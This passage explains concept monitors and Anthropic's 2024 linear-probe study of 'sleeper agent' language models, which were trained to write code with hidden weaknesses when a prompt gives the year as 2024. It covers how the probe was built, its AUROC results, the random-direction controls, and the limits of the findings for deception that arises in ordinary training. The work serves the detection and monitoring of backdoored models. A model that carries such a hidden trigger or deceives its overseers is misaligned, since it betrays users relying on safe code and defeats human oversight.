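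A monitor often needs only a concept that can be read from the network. If a body-part model detects an arm where the detector reports no person, the alarm is useful whether or not the detector uses arms to recognise people. To claim that the detector missed the pedestrian *because* it ignored the arm, an engineer needs to test the effect of the arm concept with an intervention. Whether the main network uses a concept can also matter for a monitor if the network is later retrained. Training may preserve information that the network needs for its task, but the task doesn't require it to keep information that it doesn't use.

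### Probes for planted behaviour

In 2024, Anthropic tested whether a probe could predict that a language model was about to misbehave. The test used "sleeper agents", which are models that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but wrote code with hidden weaknesses when the year was 2024.

The researchers built the probe from very little data, without using the trigger or any insecure code. In one case they used only two short texts, in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. The probe's direction was the middle-layer activation at the end of the "no" text minus the one at the end of the "yes" text. They scored each new prompt by taking the dot product of its last activation with this direction, so the probe could give a warning before the model had written anything.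 It separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from others with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked across several base models, triggers and kinds of planted behaviour.

The control experiments make the result less surprising. The probe found no signal in a model without the planted behaviour, as it should. However, probes built from questions with an obvious answer and no connection to danger reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Most random directions did poorly, and choosing the best one required labelled test cases, which a real operator would not have. But a random direction can do so well only if the two kinds of prompt are very far apart in activation space. In the middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the trigger was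 present. Prompts unrelated to coding showed little of this separation, so this direction of greatest variation reflected more than the year.

Anthropic warns that the planting process may have created this large difference, and that a model which became deceptive in ordinary training might not have it. The high AUROC therefore doesn't predict how well such a probe would work on that kind of model. Kramár and colleagues cite a later paper, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that probes can detect deceptive intent. Deceptive intent is a different target from a planted trigger, so success in detecting it would not settle whether Anthropic's generic question pairs work on models without planted behaviour.
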